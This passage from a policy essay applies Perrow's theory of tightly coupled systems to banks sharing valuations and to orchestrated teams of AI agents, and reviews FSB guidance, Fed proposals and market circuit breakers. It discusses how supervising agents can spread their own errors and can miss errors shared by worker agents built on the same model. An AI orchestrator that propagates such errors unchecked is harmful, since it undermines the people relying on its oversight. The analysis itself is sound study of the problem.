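A fixed minimum can also act like the threshold in a circuit breaker. If banks must always hold a required reserve, a bank that gets close to the minimum will stop lending or sell assets to stay above it. When a shock pushes many banks close to the minimum, they all do this at once, which makes the shock worse. A rule can let banks use the reserve in an emergency and rebuild it later, but then someone has to decide what counts as an emergency.

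### Perrow's dilemma about authority

Of Perrow's two conditions, tight coupling calls for central control and interactive complexity calls for local discretion. He doubted that one organization could have both.

The ten banks would face the same problem if a shared valuation service went wrong. A central authority could tell them all to stop using its figures within minutes, but it might not know that the figures were wrong. A loan officer who has visited one of the warehouses might know, but she can only stop one loan. If the authority waits for enough loan officers to report the error, the wrong figures keep spreading. If every officer may overrule the service, some will reject good valuations, and the banks will no longer know which of each other's loans rest on the same figures.

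In December, the central control behind Cloudflare's kill switch worked exactly as intended, and it carried a fault to every server before anyone could notice an odd result. In November, tight restrictions on access kept capable people from acting. Giving more staff emergency access fixes that problem, but it also lets more people, or an attacker who steals one of their accounts, make a harmful change in a hurry.

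Central coordination of AI agents might seem to escape Perrow's dilemma. His central manager is slow and can understand only so much, whereas an orchestrating agent can read every message from the others and respond in seconds. It could therefore combine central control with detailed local knowledge.

The experiments with teams of agents only partly support this idea. Supervising agents filtered out most of the workers' errors but spread their own errors to the whole team. The hybrid teams, which came closest to having both kinds of authority, had the most coordination failures.

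An orchestrator can also use only the information it receives. If the fact that would expose an error is in a deed or a loan officer's memory, reading messages faster will not reveal it. More instruments would help, but Perrow worries about connections that nobody thought to monitor. If the orchestrator and the other agents run on the same model, it may also miss the same errors they do.

Faster coordination therefore removes one cause of the dilemma, the delay in passing local knowledge to the centre, but leaves the hidden connections in place. It helps most inside one company, which can give an orchestrator access to everything it owns. Competing banks, or a hospital and an insurer disputing a bill, are unlikely to let one agent read all their records, and they would disagree about whose goals it should serve. Slowing the links is less ambitious but avoids the problem, because people can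 consult before they act if there is enough time between a wrong figure and its consequences. This is close to Perrow's conclusion that the system has to change and become less efficient.

### Which proposals reach beyond a single firm

The Financial Stability Board's 2026 guidance on AI agents, the year's most prominent supervisory proposal, deals almost entirely with what each firm should do internally. According to Inc. Russia, the draft advised firms to decide in advance where they will use agents, which actions to forbid, and which safeguards should take effect when an agent departs from its instructions. The draft named disruption of connected systems as a danger, but these measures, like the human approvals that both versions recommend, are for individual firms to adopt.

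These measures can still reduce the number of errors that leave a firm. A person who approves a large payment protects the recipient's bank as well as her own. But she sees only her own bank's side of the payment, and neither she nor her bank is responsible for a wrong figure once other institutions have copied it.

Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve asked for measures that would have a bank establish whose agent is making a request and confirm that the customer agreed. These checks apply to a link between separate parties, a bank and its customer's agent. They would not cover two banks that exchange wrong figures through authorized agents.

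To address the connections as a whole, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends mapping how agents interact and, for risks of the kind Perrow described, using a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's accident model. A supervisor would still have to decide who draws the map and who must supply the information for it.

The American circuit breakers are an example of a rule that governs the links between markets. Every stock exchange applies the same halts at the same moment, and the exchanges test the system together four times a year. After March 2020 the main futures exchange changed its limits from 5% to 7% to match those for shares, and agreed to reopen five minutes before the stock market so that prices could begin to settle. The working group also recommended an independent second calculation of the S&P 500, because a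 single wrong value of the index could halt every market needlessly or prevent a halt that was needed.

A comparable rule for shared figures could require the supplier of a figure to keep a list of its recipients and tell all of them when it changes. Michigan's agency would then have had to notify the credit bureaus and tax authorities each time it reversed a finding of fraud. Suppliers would have to maintain the lists, and recipients would have to act on the notices. The lists would also be sensitive, because they would show which lenders and employers had looked up which people. Stock exchanges could agree on such duties because they have a short list of members, one shared index and a common regulator. A lender, a landlord and a tax office that all have a record of the same false debt usually answer to different regulators, and may not know that the others have it.
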